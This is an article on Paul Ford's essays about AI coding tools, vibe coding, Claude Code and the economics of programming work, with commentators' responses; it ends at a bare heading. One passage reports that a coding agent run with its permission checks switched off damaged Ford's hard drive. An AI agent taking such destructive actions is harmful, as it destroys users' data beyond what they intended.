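# Paul Ford's essays on generative AI and the future of programming work

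## Ford's background and his view of AI coding before November 2025

Paul Ford is an American writer and programmer who has spent his career explaining software to non-programmers and running companies that build it for them. Since 2022, much of his writing has been about generative AI, especially what happens to programmers and to firms like his own when AI can write the code.

Ford became widely known in 2015 with "What Is Code?", an essay that filled a whole issue of Bloomberg Businessweek. He recalled in WNYC Studios' *Behind the Code Curtain* that he first turned in six thousand words, expecting the editors to cut them, but they kept asking for more until the draft reached 38,000. The essay set out to explain code and the habits of the 18 million people who then wrote it, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *What Is Code?*, which also quotes editor Josh Tyrangiel's introduction: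 "The world belongs to people who code." Slate (2015) admired the prose but guessed that readers would remember the length better than the ideas. The essay won a National Magazine Award, according to Design Better's 2026 podcast profile, *Paul Ford*. Ford called himself a "middling programmer" at the time. By 2024 he no longer programmed for a living, and he now writes code mostly for pleasure.

He also co-founded Postlight, a software consultancy, which is a firm that designs and builds software for clients and usually charges for its staff's time. Postlight grew to 100 people before the IT company NTT Data bought it in 2022, according to Rosenverse's *Paul Ford*. Ford then started Aboard with his business partner, Rich Ziade. They also share a podcast and both write a weekly newsletter, so some of the opinions published under Aboard's name are Ziade's rather than Ford's.

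Aboard took a while to settle on a business. Its first product was a consumer app for saving links as picture cards, and Ziade later told Fast Company Middle East that "we lost our minds for a little bit." In June 2025 the company relaunched as a maker of business software, and Ford explained the process in *How Aboard Works*. A customer types a description of the business into a box and answers some questions. Ford's test case was a company with a pumpkin patch, apple orchard and hayrides that had to schedule large groups and keep track of seasonal workers. AI programs turn the answers into an outline of the application, in a notation called the Blueprint that people can also read and edit. Aboard's system then assembles a working web application from the outline, using components that human engineers wrote. This takes three to five minutes, after which Aboard's staff spend some weeks fitting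 the result to the client's data and rules.

Ford told Fast Company's reporter John Pavlus, "We do not let AI near the code," and repeated the remark with some pride in *Fast Company on Aboard* (August 2025). He reasoned that the first three to six months of a large company's software project involve little code and are spent on meetings about what to build, so Aboard used AI there. This gave Ford a commercial interest in the failings of rival tools that did let AI write the code, and his criticisms of them need to be read with that in mind. He also used such tools constantly, though, and liked them.

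### Confidence without quality

AI coding tools use large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in response to an instruction, called a prompt. Program code is also text, so ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can write it on request.

In a May 2024 WIRED column, "Generative AI Is Totally Shameless. I Want to Be It", Ford argued that AI does everything badly and with complete assurance. He wrote that it fills every gap with nonsense, made-up facts and links to websites that do not exist. He called AI "a totally shameless technology", and meant this partly as praise. He thought its shamelessness made it a disaster, but it was also the quality he loved most, and he wished he had more of it himself.

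A few months later he ran into the same confidence in code. For *How to Skip the Boring Bits of Coding*, published on 3 September 2024, he asked Claude for a round knob that would spin on the screen. He got a misshapen oval, and when he asked again for a circle, he got a worse oval, then more ovals. Eventually he looked at the code and found that Claude had put the styling instructions in two places, so one set overrode the other. He deleted some of them and the knob worked. The fix took a minute or two because he had seen the same fault so often in his own programs. He thought a beginner might have lost hours to it.

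Ford compared coding with AI to a building site, where the person is the architect and the AI is a carpenter who won't ask many questions and may put the windows in the floor if the drawing is vague. Writing the first prompt was the hardest part, and it still took some knowledge of how code works.

Most of the piece is cheerful, though. Ford had a folder of nearly 100 small projects from over ten years, most of them incomplete because he could not face the final documentation, tests, configuration, and fiddling with databases. AI turned out to be very good at this work. He had watched many professional projects fail at the same stage, as the list of things to check before launch grew and people burned out or quit. He recommended the tools to anyone who understood computers and was easily bored.

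Two weeks later, in *Hedging Our Bets*, Ford put numbers on what might follow. He and Ziade had been arguing about the next three years of the software business and had ended up with several bets rather than a single forecast.

| Ford and Ziade's odds, September 2024 | What happens over three years |
|---|---|
| 5% | AI turns out to be almost entirely hot air, because the code still needs so much human work |
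| 15% | Code generation becomes one more feature of programmers' tools, which they take for granted like tab completion |
| 60% | AI makes software much easier to release, but bureaucracy keeps big organisations five or ten years behind |
| 15% | Early adopters save millions of dollars, and competitors must use AI to grow or to cut teams and IT budgets |
| 5% | Companies "hire AI" instead of building teams or bringing in consultants, and the whole industry resets |

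Ford discussed programmers' careers when describing the full reset. He wrote that it would leave the world with either a billion new programmers or one-tenth as many people in software, and he did not choose between them. Consultancies, the business he had just left and was about to re-enter, would have to start over. He and Ziade gave the full reset a 5% chance.

Their caution came from Ford's doubts about how quickly companies would adopt AI, not from a low opinion of the tools. He already rated AI's code at about the level of a junior programmer's, and he thought OpenAI's new o1 model could lay out the structure of a system about as well as a senior architect. But he pointed out that most companies sell carpets or run transit systems and don't want to be first with anything, and that no technology had transformed a world economy in less than decades. His forecast could therefore hold even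 if AI became much more capable, and would fail only if organisations changed their habits faster than they had in the past.

### Which steps to skip

In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for a much looser way of working with an LLM, which is to make software by prompting an AI and letting it fix its own errors, without reading the code. Karpathy reported that he accepted every change the AI proposed and pasted error messages back in without comment, which usually fixed the problem. The programmer Simon Willison calls vibe coding the "less responsible subset" of AI-assisted programming. Ford worked in both ways, and in *Bad Vibes Coding*, an essay published on 25 March 2025, he tried to decide when each one makes sense.

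Ford starts by admitting that his instincts are poor. He thought Twitter was shallow nonsense and loathed JavaScript and React, which much of the web now runs on, but all three succeeded. So when a new technology shocks him, he tries to ignore the shock and apply a test he credits to Ziade: good technologies let people skip steps. It then matters which steps they skip and whether anyone will miss them.

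Ford sees no loss in giving up many programming tasks. He lists remembering obscure syntax for shell scripts (files of typed commands), converting video and audio with ffmpeg and sox, writing unit tests (small automatic checks on single pieces of code), packaging Python or JavaScript into modules, and almost anything to do with version control (the system that records changes to code). Karpathy's example of vibe coding, asking the AI to halve the padding on a sidebar, is another such task. Ford found changing the padding interesting about 20 years ago and has since done it thousands of times in what he calls "a sort of numb fog".

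Ford says these tasks teach little new to the person doing them. That is surely true for a veteran like him, but less obviously true for someone in the first month of learning to build web pages, who may still learn from them. Whether a step is safe to skip seems to depend on how often a person has already done it.

Ford gives data migration as an example of a step he cannot skip. A migration moves an organisation's records from one system to another, which typically stores them in a different form. Ford can ask an LLM to write the code for this, but he has no guarantee that it has taken account of all the data he gave it. So he thinks very hard about the prompt, reviews the resulting code and writes tests. He also has the program produce plenty of logs and reports, so that he can check whether it works without relying on the LLM's account of it. Then he writes more small programs to check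 that repeated runs give consistent results. All this requires him to understand the problem well enough to explain it to "an easily confused robot", which he concedes is good for his own clarity of mind, and he describes the whole process as "basically…programming".

Ford does not explain why the sidebar and the migration turn out so differently, but the reason is probably that Karpathy's method depends on visible errors. A sidebar with the wrong padding looks wrong, and a program that crashes prints a message to paste back in. A migration that drops one customer record in every five hundred may finish without an error message, and nobody will know until one of those customers calls. To catch the error sooner, somebody has to look for it and have some idea where to look. This would also explain why Ford lists unit tests among the chores he is glad to hand over but relies on tests to check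 his migration. He can delegate writing the tests while still deciding what they should check.

### Speed and learning

The rest of *Bad Vibes Coding* is about how vibe coding affects the programmer. Ford argues that people traditionally reach a solution over weeks or months, and come to know their data, their programming language and the problem itself along the way, whereas an LLM produces hundreds of lines a minute. The programmer reads them, responds and gets hundreds more, and the effect on the mind can be like "eating a pound of dense nougat". In the slower process, people made small mistakes and worked out why, which taught them to solve other problems later. Vibe coding, he writes, "is actually bad for you and for your career." He adds that programming used to reward people with a sense of mastery, which came from knowing what the computer was doing, and that vibe coding reverses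 this.

He illustrates the point with his piano lessons. After a year of teaching himself, he could play fairly complex pieces and thought he was doing well. Then he found a teacher, who noticed at once that he could not hold a tempo and did not know how to practise. The teacher started him on "The Little Tugboat", from a children's book with notes the size of dimes. Ford thinks the teacher was right and that there was no other way.

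This is thin evidence, since it consists of one man's impressions of his own work and an analogy. The analogy is also weak, because a piano student wants to be able to play, whereas a company that orders software wants the software and does not much care whether the programmer learned from writing it. Ford's argument therefore matters to employers only as long as some of the work still requires knowledge that people gain slowly. His own stories suggest that in 2024 and 2025 it did. He fixed the spinning knob because he had years of experience with similar faults, and he distrusted the migration because he knew how migrations go wrong. If the tools came to handle such cases reliably, the career argument would be much weaker, leaving mainly the argument that learning is worthwhile in itself.

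### Who supplies the meaning

By the summer Ford had a more general account of what the person contributes. *Language (and Code) Without Thought*, from late July 2025, takes its idea from Rusty Foster, who writes the newsletter Today in Tabs. Foster observed that until LLMs, only thinking beings had produced coherent language, so nobody had needed to tell language and thought apart. LLMs produce language with no thought behind it.

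Ford noticed that programming runs in roughly the opposite direction. A programmer writes ideas down in a programming language, and another program translates that text into machine code, which runs billions of times a second and has no connection left to human meaning. Physically, it is just switches turning on and off. Programmers are therefore used to working with something very fast and, as Ford puts it, "absolutely as dumb as a rock". Older engineers expect everything to break and write their code defensively. When they use an LLM, they take meaningless text from one machine, make something useful of it, and pass it to another machine that doesn't understand it either. Ford found this funny and more inspiring than sad, and he gives it as a reason he enjoys the technology so much. He also noticed that many of the most left-wing programmers he knew accepted every argument against AI but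 still would not give up their coding bots.

In the essay, Ford says he can usually tell within a second or two whether a person has put work into something, because human work is "lumpy": paragraphs vary in length, and some functions in a program run much longer than others. AI output is smooth, which to him means incomplete. His own product, Aboard, generates working applications in five minutes, but he calls them "not yet lumpy" because they lack an organisation's old data and strange business rules. He did not expect that people would soon be able to enter a prompt and get finished software back. He quoted and endorsed a passage from Pavlus's Fast Company profile that called instant finished software a fantasy.

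This forecast is consistent with Ford's delight, in September 2024, at how well AI finished things, because the two pieces are about different kinds of finishing. His hobby projects needed documentation and configuration, which follow patterns set by millions of earlier projects. A bank's software depends on facts about that bank, and nobody can write those into a prompt before finding out what they are. Even a brilliant human programmer could not finish the bank's system from a one-paragraph request, so the forecast does not depend on whether LLMs think, and Foster's premise on that point is open to dispute. A tool that collected the missing facts by itself, reading the old database and questioning the staff, could undermine the forecast, but Ford did not consider that possibility in the essay.

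### The wish for a boring technology

Ford also wrote repeatedly in 2025 that he wanted AI to stabilize. A person can learn a craft only if the tools behave consistently from month to month, and for several years AI tools had not. In *The More Things Change* (1 April), he wrote that AI felt like "a totally different tool" each time he sat down to build something with it, and that it was no fun to build on something so unstable.

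That spring Ford thought he saw signs that AI was becoming more predictable. AI companies were releasing ordinary products with better documentation, and common standards were appearing. The Chinese company DeepSeek had caused excitement with a faster, cheaper model, the kind of improvement that usually excites the technology industry. At Aboard, a small team of engineers had spent about half a year learning to write systems that prompt an LLM and check that the data it returns is what they expected. Ford asked the head of engineering whether the same request would now produce the same result, and the answer was basically yes. He compared this with the Macintosh control panel, whose 1980s designs today's users would still recognise. "The money is in innovation, but the careers are in predictability," he wrote, though he allowed that it was probably too early to declare AI predictable.

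Ford wanted AI to become a stable, documented technology with skills that people could learn. By October 2025, when WIRED published his essay "The Argument for Letting AI Burn It All Down", he had come to think that the flood of investment stood in the way. He wrote that while a bubble is big, every idea feels like a billion-dollar idea, and he longed for "cheap ideas from strangers". He proposed the ratio of conferences to blogging as a rough gauge of the state of things. On Ftrain, his personal site, he described the essay in milder terms than its title, saying that he did not exactly welcome an AI crash but was excited about what would come after one. He and Ziade also discussed a possible crash on their podcast that month, and Ziade's episode summaries mention falling traffic to vibe-coding tools and analysts invoking 1929.

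Ford admitted in the essay that a crash could sink his own company. That counts in his favour, since most founders of AI startups had good reason to argue the opposite. However, the link between a crash and a stable technology is weaker than he suggests. A crash does not itself produce documentation, and the signs of maturity he had listed in April all appeared while investment was still high. His hope draws on one reasonable precedent, the years after the dot-com crash of the early 2000s, which he and Ziade had discussed in the spring as a time when new technology flourished on little money.

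The following month Anthropic put new models into Claude Code, its coding agent. In Every's *Anthropic's Newest Model Blew This Founder's Mind*, Ford agreed with his interviewer, Dan Shipper, that the result was a step change.

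## The New York Times essay: cheaper software and less valuable programmers

Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI tool that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps without a person approving each one. With an ordinary chatbot, the user pastes the code into a file, runs it and reports what broke. A coding agent does this itself by opening and searching files and running commands on the user's computer. The computer's output, including any error messages, goes back to the LLM as part of the next prompt. The LLM then produces another command or code change, and the loop continues until the program works or the agent gets stuck.

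In the Every interview, just after Thanksgiving 2025, Shipper attributed Claude Code's power to how basic these tools are. The agent can do anything a person can do by typing commands, including things Anthropic never planned for. Ford was more struck that Claude Code now kept evaluating and improving its own output, which let it produce much more complex programs. He had previously thought of vibe coding as chaotic, with many loose ends and a very long last mile, which is the work between a convincing prototype and software that people can depend on. The newest models, including Opus 4.5, seemed better to him but "not like 9,000 times better", and he called the change in Claude Code a step in the product rather than in the technology.

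The timing supports him, because he had begun to change his mind before Opus 4.5 came out.

### A weekend for $150

That autumn Anthropic launched a browser version of Claude Code and gave every Pro subscriber $1,000 in credits, which expired on 18 November. Ford decided to see what it was like to use about $100 of credits a day. He described the result on 11 November in *Claude Code for Web Ruined My Brain*, on Ftrain. He had built five projects over a weekend with $150 of the credits, often by typing a request into his phone, getting on a train and checking back half an hour later.

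One was a music program for the Mac, written in Swift, a language Ford doesn't know. Another was a copy of Owncast, a video-streaming program he uses to watch old movies with other dads, some of whom had complained about the chat. He also revived an old project for drawing timelines and moved his blog out of an obscure data format he had invented in 1999. For the fifth project, he turned a US government database with about 8,000 variables in 50 tables into a searchable web application.

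In March Ford had been happy to hand over padding but wary of handing over migrations, yet in November the padding gave him more trouble. He spent "a painful hour" trying to get it right in the music program, but called the migration work "exemplary". His verdict on the migration is the best evidence in the piece because he knows the subject thoroughly and could notice mistakes. He was less emphatic about the government database, which he said "more or less works". He also admitted that he had created a lot of technical debt (shortcuts that make a program harder to change later), but thought he now had a tool to deal with it.

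Later that month, Ford ran Claude Code with the option "--dangerously-skip-permissions", and the agent damaged the contents of his hard drive. Claude Code normally requires approval before it takes risky actions, but this option turns that check off. Ford wrote on Ftrain that he lost only about two painful hours because he had backed everything up. Someone without backups could have lost much more, which matters for his later claim that ordinary people can take up these tools.

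Ford's expertise also helped him in less obvious ways. At Thanksgiving, a friend's father told him he was copying a politician's newsletters into a spreadsheet for opposition research, and Ford built him a searchable index on his phone before dessert. He told Every that this was easy because he already knew how to structure such a search system. His synthesizers took longer. Claude's first attempt was mediocre, so Ford had it collect books on digital signal processing into a small database for reference. He then told it to find good open-source libraries, which are collections of code that anyone may reuse, and to build only on those. After days of this preparation, he could ask for a copy of the TR-808 drum machine and get one in 20 minutes. Ford thought this kind of preparation, one level above the program itself, was the skill people would need.

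### What $350,000 used to buy

Ford described these experiences to a much larger audience on 18 February 2026, in a guest essay for The New York Times. It ran under several headlines. Willison (2026) linked to it as "The A.I. Disruption We've Been Waiting for Has Arrived", Elezea (2026) as "The A.I. Disruption Has Arrived, and It Sure Is Fun", and Mill (2026) as "The A.I. Disruption Is Actually Here, and It's Not Terrible". All three are more cheerful than the essay, in which Ford also describes himself as obsolete.

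Ford's argument starts with price. In the passage Willison quotes, he says he would have paid $25,000 to have his personal website rebuilt, and would have charged $350,000 to convert a large, messy data set for a friend. The second figure is a full retail price from 2021, covering a product manager, a designer and two engineers, one of them senior, for four to six months, plus maintenance. Ford says he can now do such work on evenings and weekends with a $200-a-month Claude subscription.

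The agency's price of $350,000 would pay for 1,750 months of Claude, or almost 146 years, but this compares a finished job with a tool and leaves out the labor of the person using it. Four people working for four to six months make 16 to 24 person-months, so the agency was charging roughly $14,600 to $21,900 per person-month, or $91 to $137 an hour at 160 hours a month. An estimate of 40 hours for Ford's work on his friend's data is probably high, given that he built five projects in a weekend.

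| | Agency at 2021 prices | Ford with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 16 to 24 person-months | 40 hours (assumed) |
| Labour cost at the agency's rate | included in the price | about $3,600 to $5,500 |
| Software subscription | not counted | $200 |
| Total | $350,000 | about $3,800 to $5,700 |

On these assumptions the job is still 60 to 90 times cheaper, but Ford's time accounts for about 95% of the remaining cost. An experienced consultant would also charge more than the average rate for a team that included junior people. The subscription is such a small share of the cost that some readers' doubts about whether its price would stay at $200 matter less than they seem to. Even if Claude cost ten times as much, the saving would be very large.

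A bigger weakness in the comparison is that the two jobs are not quite the same. The friend's data set is almost certainly the government database from the November weekend. Ford told Every that a friend had asked him about IPEDS, a federal database in which colleges report their majors, tuition and student demographics, and that an agency would have needed hundreds of thousands of dollars to staff the work. If so, he was putting a full professional price on an application that he had earlier said "more or less works", though he may have improved it by February. An agency would also have spent much of the four to six months finding out what its client wanted, which Ford could skip because he decided for himself what to build. He later told Design Better that "the coding is really fast, but the thinking is actually not that much faster."

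The $200 also leaves out maintenance, which Ford mentions as an extra in the old price. Someone still has to fix the application when the government changes its data, and for now Ford does that for free. He also counts only the work that succeeds, limiting his claim to times "when the stars align and my prompts work out", and gives no figure for the hours he loses when his prompts fail.

It is also doubtful that anyone would pay $350,000 now. That was what an agency would once have charged, and the friend had evidently not paid it. Ford acknowledged the problem in the Every interview, saying he had felt powerful until he realised everyone else was getting the same power, as if the ultimate Pokémon were turning up in every mailbox. A client who knows that several people can do the job in a week will not pay for six months. The $350,000 is therefore a fair measure of how far the cost of production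 has fallen, but not of how much wealth Ford creates on a weekend.

### Software that wants to ship

The second part of the argument concerns what software companies are for. Ford uses the term "ship risk" for the chance that a software product is late or never released, and he spent his career trying to reduce it. He told Every that he used to train his engineers to say no, because clients would keep asking for additions until the project was too big to ship, then call him on a Saturday to yell at him. Ziade had a rule that "there's no bad news 90 days out", because clients will usually help solve a problem if they hear about it three months early but will panic if they hear about it three days before the deadline.

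Agencies refuse requests because agreeing to the wrong one can waste months. If the work takes an afternoon, they can build what the client asks for, show it to the client and throw it away. Much of the planning and negotiation then becomes unnecessary, as do some of the jobs of the people who do it. Ford asks, "What if software suddenly wanted to ship?", and imagines the bureaucracy disappearing. Slashdot's *Has the AI Disruption Arrived* quotes his verdict on the programs he makes on his phone: "It might fail a company's quality test, but it would meet every deadline."

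This is convincing for the part of ship risk that comes from slow coding, but Ford's stories about his agency are mostly about people. He called software development a social process and described his working life as managing difficult people who usually hated him and each other, and faster coding does not make them agree. In the autumn of 2025 he had already seen product managers building apps without engineers, engineers building them without product managers, and designers trying to do without both. An organisation where this happens may soon have three working versions of the same app, and it still has to choose one, connect it to its records and make somebody responsible for it. Ford's own projects avoided this problem because their users were himself, his friends and one friend's father. By August 2026 he was more cautious. In *Why Is It So Hard To Ship With AI?*, Nielsen (2026) quotes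 him warning that people who make software with a prompt are creating it to satisfy themselves.

### Code that only has to work

Ford concedes that his AI-made programs are worse than software made to order for one client, but he thinks this will often not matter. In the extracts on Slashdot, he points out that most software is already bad, and argues that people judge it differently from AI-written articles or AI video. "Code just has to work," he writes. Someone filling in an expense report wants to finish it, while a reader may want contact with another human mind.

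He had been less sure in November, when he told Every that AI apps might have a glaze all over them, like the one people had learned to see in AI images, but that the apps were too new for anyone to see it yet. He then partly withdrew the idea because a program either gets the record from the database or it doesn't. He was also less confident than in July that he could spot human work at a glance. Looking at vibe-coded apps at a conference, he could not tell whether their makers had spent months or minutes on them.

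If Ford cannot tell, most users cannot either, which supports his claim that they won't mind where the code came from. But it also means they will miss silent errors of the sort he guarded against in migrations, such as an online shop storing addresses where strangers can read them. Ford's standard suits a personal timeline or a chat window for movie night, but medical records and payroll still need an expert's check.

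Ford does not deny this. In a paragraph that Elezea quotes, he lists the main objections to vibe coding and calls them all "true and valid": data centres use billions of gallons of water, the code can be bad and insecure, the apps all look alike, and the real value is in people. He replies that serious people also dismissed the web, blogging and the cloud, and all three succeeded. He leaves out the technologies that serious people were right to dismiss. His reply is a reasonable warning against assuming that AI coding will go away, but it does not answer the objections, because a technology can become widespread and still produce insecure code.

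### Less valuable programmers

Ford applies the argument to himself near the end of the essay. "The simple truth is that I am less valuable than I used to be," he writes, adding that it stings. He has become more productive by any ordinary measure, but he means that his skill was expensive because it was rare and is now less rare.

In the Every interview, Ford was more worried about other people. He put the number of developers in the world at about 50 million and mentioned the 600,000 jobs at Accenture, one of the largest consultancies. He said their core product had been "radically devalued". He expected there would still be jobs, and he could imagine a good outcome in which engineers used their new speed to clear their organisations' backlogs. But he no longer felt able to tell people in good faith to calm down. He was most alarmed that people saw the change coming and made no plans for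 it, since everyone had a reason why their own job would still be necessary. In the essay, he describes a different strain on programmers who still have plenty to do. yjsoon (2026), in *Annoyingly Excited*, quotes his remark that excited developers are coding "to the point of burnout" and agrees from experience, with six to ten projects under way at once and a day job that is suffering.

Ford weighs these losses against all the software that nobody has built. In the passage Mill quotes, he says he collects "stories of software woe". A friend at an immigration nonprofit has to click endlessly to produce essential reports. Small-business owners run everything by email and lose orders. His doctor spends much of each appointment tapping at the hospital's records system. Ford believes that millions of useful programs, perhaps billions, don't exist because the people who need them cannot find the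 budget, so they make do with spreadsheets and to-do lists. He writes that it "might be a good trade, long term" if AI gives these people the software they deserve.

Economists would recognise the part of this argument that says when something becomes cheaper, people buy more of it, and the workers who make it can end up with more to do. But the agency job in Ford's example would have taken 16 to 24 person-months, or about 2,600 to 3,800 hours. If the same job now takes 40 hours, agencies need between 64 and 96 times as many jobs to keep the same people busy. Most projects will not shrink as much as this one, which had no client and used public data. If the hours for a project fall by half, demand only has to double. In 2026 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued, in an essay that Willison linked to, that the evidence was already enough to reject the story of mass layoffs among software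 engineers.

Ford's version of the argument has a further problem, because he does not expect the people with unmet needs to hire programmers. FlowingData quotes his prediction that, if vibe coding gets a little better and more reliable, "people won't have to wait on us." He expects them to watch some videos and build the software themselves. He says he could teach someone to make a complex web app in a few weeks, and that in six months they could do much of what took him 20 years to learn. This would be wonderful for the small business that loses orders, but it would bring no work to a consultant at Accenture. One group gains from the "trade" and another loses, and the first group's gains do not compensate the second.

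The gains are also uneven. In Ford's three stories, only the small businesses clearly lack software because they can't afford it. The nonprofit worker and the doctor already have software, but it is bad. However cheap software becomes, the doctor can't replace a hospital's records system with one she made herself, because the hospital chose the system and other people's safety depends on it. She benefits only if the hospital or its supplier spends its savings on improving the system for doctors. The gains come soonest to people who control their own data, can tolerate a few mistakes and don't need anyone's permission, such as Ford and, to a lesser extent, a shop owner.

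They also have to be able to learn. Dash (2025), in *Vibe Coding*, agrees that these tools let many people make apps they otherwise couldn't have made. Ford's estimates are less settled than the essay suggests. He told Every in November that people could start building meaningful things after two weeks of training, but would need about two years to build just about anything. In the same conversation he said of Claude Code, "you can't put a civilian in front of that interface." His earlier warning that vibe coding stops programmers from learning is also hard to reconcile with the six-month promise, unless the newcomers never need the knowledge he gained slowly. By September 2026 he had partly changed his mind, writing in a passage Willison quotes that now everyone could code, it was clearer "why many shouldn't."

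Ford has a commercial reason to believe in unmet demand. He calls the spreadsheets and procurement forms that people use in place of proper programs "latent software", and turning them into real software is Aboard's business. But he also has direct evidence of the demand, because children's health charities, scientists and climate groups had been telling him that they wanted to use AI to get through their plans faster. These organisations could gain a great deal and still pay someone for help, so they are the most hopeful part of his case for programmers. A small firm that could never have sold a charity a $350,000 project might sell it one for $10,000. The programmers who do this work will need to understand the charity as well as the code, and they may not be the people the large consultancies let go.

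### Tiresome dudes

Ford criticises his own industry in the essay, writing that it is famous for saying no or for selling people things they don't need, and that its members have earned their reputation as "a lot of really tiresome dudes". He says that the people he loves hate AI and the people he hates love it. Speaking to Every, he criticised the AI companies' leaders for their friendliness with Donald Trump and for what he called a tin ear. In his example, an illustrator hopes to make a living and take the family on a single vacation, and Silicon Valley answers that a universal basic income will take care of it. Ford included himself among those responsible, saying "we have to own that because we got to keep all the money."

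Ford told Shipper that only regulation and oversight could break the cycle in which AI companies are shocked by each new harm and then turn defensive, though he thought American society was showing little interest in either. The rule he described in most detail was something like a nutrition label for an LLM, which would tell users where its training data came from so that huge copyright cases would not surprise them. Such a label might help writers and illustrators get paid for their work. It would do little for programmers, because their problem is that the tools are good at programming. Ford proposed no policy for them, but he asked "Who gets to talk about that?" of a 50-million-person industry whose product is losing its value.

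## How commentators received the Times essay

Bloggers who liked the essay tended to quote the same lines, in which Ford says that the people he loves hate AI and the people he hates love it. Willison thought the lines captured a tension in the programming community. Jason Kottke, in *Paul Ford on AI and the Infinite Software Era*, introduced the essay with only those lines. Iain MacLeod (2026), in *It's not the tech I hate, it's their fans*, also quoted them, and wrote that Ford had caught the "fun and frightening mood" better than MacLeod could. Elezea concluded that people can grieve for what they have lost and still be optimistic about what AI will bring.

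These readers' posts are good evidence that other people in technology shared Ford's mixture of delight and dread, but they hardly test his prices or his forecast. Willison trusted Ford on the economics because the former head of a respected consultancy is "well positioned to evaluate the potential impact". That is a good reason to trust Ford's old prices, since estimating the cost of software was his job, but a weaker reason to trust his forecast for programmers, where nobody had experience to draw on. Ford had advised readers to hop on the freight train if nobody can stop it. Nathan Yau of FlowingData replied that we don't know where the train is headed, and called himself "cautiously pessimistic".

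### Shumer, HotAir and DeLong

Earlier that month the entrepreneur Matt Shumer had published a viral essay, "Something Big Is Happening", to explain the speed of AI to his sceptical father. yjsoon, who teaches, enjoyed Ford's essay much more and called Shumer's "drastically more hyperbolic". *Another Essay Suggesting the 'AI Disruption' Is Here*, on the conservative site HotAir, treated Ford's essay as confirmation of Shumer's. It described the main difference as the date of the breakthrough, which Ford put in November and Shumer in early February.

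Shumer and Ford differed more over how much correction the work needed. Shumer said he could describe what he wanted, leave his computer for four hours and come back to finished work that needed no corrections. Ford called his results "flawed, but credible", which leaves a job for someone who can find the flaws. HotAir's view was closer to Ford's. It ruled out vibe-coded software for the Pentagon but thought it good enough for a lot of cheaper commercial work. It expected the change to be good for the economy and bad for many individual coders.

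The economist Brad DeLong, in *CROSSPOST*, republished long extracts from the essay with a historical introduction. He estimates that in each generation since 1875, about a fifth of the economy has been torn down and rebuilt to do at least five times as much. Computers first took over office jobs that followed fixed rules, such as typing, filing and calculating payrolls. Some of those tasks went to a few people with higher skills, some to machines, and many to customers serving themselves. DeLong thinks skilled office work is next, because much of it has "surprisingly low Kolmogorov complexity". This is the length of the shortest program that can produce something, so he means, loosely, that the work follows simpler patterns than people supposed.

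DeLong expects people who are good at such work to become ten times as productive, while people who barely know how to do it will manage to get by. He adds that an occupation shrinks or grows depending on how much more of its product people want as the price falls, a condition Ford left vague. At that rate, customers would have to want ten times as much software to keep the same number of programmers busy. Ford mentions that greater efficiency often increases consumption, then asks whether anyone would be surprised to hear that the big consulting firms had laid off a million people. DeLong doesn't say which way programming will go either, but his history of self-service suggests that consultants could lose work if, as Ford expects, people start making their own software.

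### Objections on Slashdot

Ford met much more hostility on Slashdot, a technology news site where most commenters use pseudonyms. The post there introduced him as the co-founder of Aboard and quoted the company's blog, so readers knew he had a business to promote. Nobody can check who the commenters are or what they have built, so their stories show only how some technical readers reacted, but readers can still judge their arguments, several of which are good.

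One comment on Slashdot was headed "Man selling software overstates its capabilities". Ford's company, Aboard, sells the kind of software whose absence he laments in the Times essay, and he jokes about having a product to sell. When Shipper said in the Every interview that they were both excited about Claude Code, Ford broke in to say, "I'm super excited about my own product." In the Times essay, he says he has spent years building "an A.I. software platform", but he doesn't name Aboard, and the byline describes him as an essayist and a technologist. A reader could finish the essay without learning that his company sells such software.

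Ford's business interest does not entirely favor the claims he makes. He tells people who need software to watch some videos and make it themselves, although his company, Aboard, would make it for them. He also changed his mind at some cost. In August 2025 he was proud that Aboard kept AI away from the code, but by February he was complaining that every leap in AI forced the company to reset its product "at great expense". The objection is a good reason to look for similar results from people with nothing to sell, and at least two appeared in the same Slashdot discussion.

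Another commenter asked for the math behind side projects "worth 100k over a weekend" and pointed out that Ford had certainly not earned that money. That is correct, since his figure is what an agency used to charge. Someone else made the sharper criticism that Ford's condition for these results, "when the stars align", normally describes something rare.

Several people objected to Ford's tolerance for bad software. One took him to mean that bad software is better than none, and gave the counterexample of a program that runs "rm -rf", a command that deletes files without asking. Ford has reason to agree, since he watched an agent damage his own hard drive. But most of the people he writes about already have some system, usually spreadsheets and email, and they lose orders with it too.

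A harder comment to answer said that programmers already struggle to get colleagues to review their work, and that testing assumes somebody knows how the code works. If AI multiplies the amount of code, the queue for review gets longer and becomes a new cause of delay. Ford's hope that software might suddenly become easy to ship depends on this not happening, and the essay doesn't discuss it.

The most specific objection concerned patient data. A commenter found a case study on Aboard's website about a dashboard that complied with HIPAA, the US law that protects the privacy of health records, and asked how anyone could verify that AI-written code would not show a record to the wrong person: "What kind of prompt do you write for that?" No prompt can guarantee that the code will keep records private. Others replied that the law covers the whole system around a program, so the program can't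 be certified on its own. One added that a leak breaks the law even if the design looked sound.

Aboard has a partial answer to this objection if human engineers still write its components, as Ford described in 2025. Its staff can also log in as someone who should not see a record and try to open it. Such tests can't prove that code is free of leaks, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The objection applies more strongly to Ford's hope that beginners will make their own software. As another commenter observed, a program may need extra permission checks or an audit trail, which is a log of who did what. A person has to know about these things to ask for them, and a clinic manager who has watched some how-to videos may not.

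Commenters also doubted that Claude would stay at $200 a month, because AI companies were losing so much money. One of Ford's few defenders replied that businesses would happily pay $5,000. That would still be cheap for a consultant replacing a team, but the immigration nonprofit in Ford's essay would pay $60,000 a year, roughly the cost of another employee, instead of $2,400. A large price rise would therefore hurt the people Ford most wants to help. Their best protection is competition, and Ford rated OpenAI's Codex about as good as Claude Code, with Google's Gemini not far behind.

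The most interesting comment in Ford's favor came from someone who is not paid to develop software, who compared coding agents with Visual Basic 6, a Microsoft programming tool from the late 1990s. Users dragged buttons and text boxes onto a window, and the tool generated much of the routine code. Many professionals panned the results, but amateurs made many useful small programs with it. The commenter had been using four AI models and reported more progress on personal projects in three months than in the year before. The projects included adding features to open-source programs in unfamiliar languages and learning to design circuit boards.

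One anonymous success story is weak evidence, but the history of Visual Basic 6 supports Ford's belief in unmet demand. People who would never have called themselves programmers wrote software once a tool made it easy enough. The commenter also recalled that many of them disappeared after Microsoft abandoned the platform, and anyone who relies on one company's coding agent runs a similar risk. The comparison is less comforting for professionals than it looks, because coding agents can do a lot of the work that Visual Basic 6 could not.

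### Whether people want to make software

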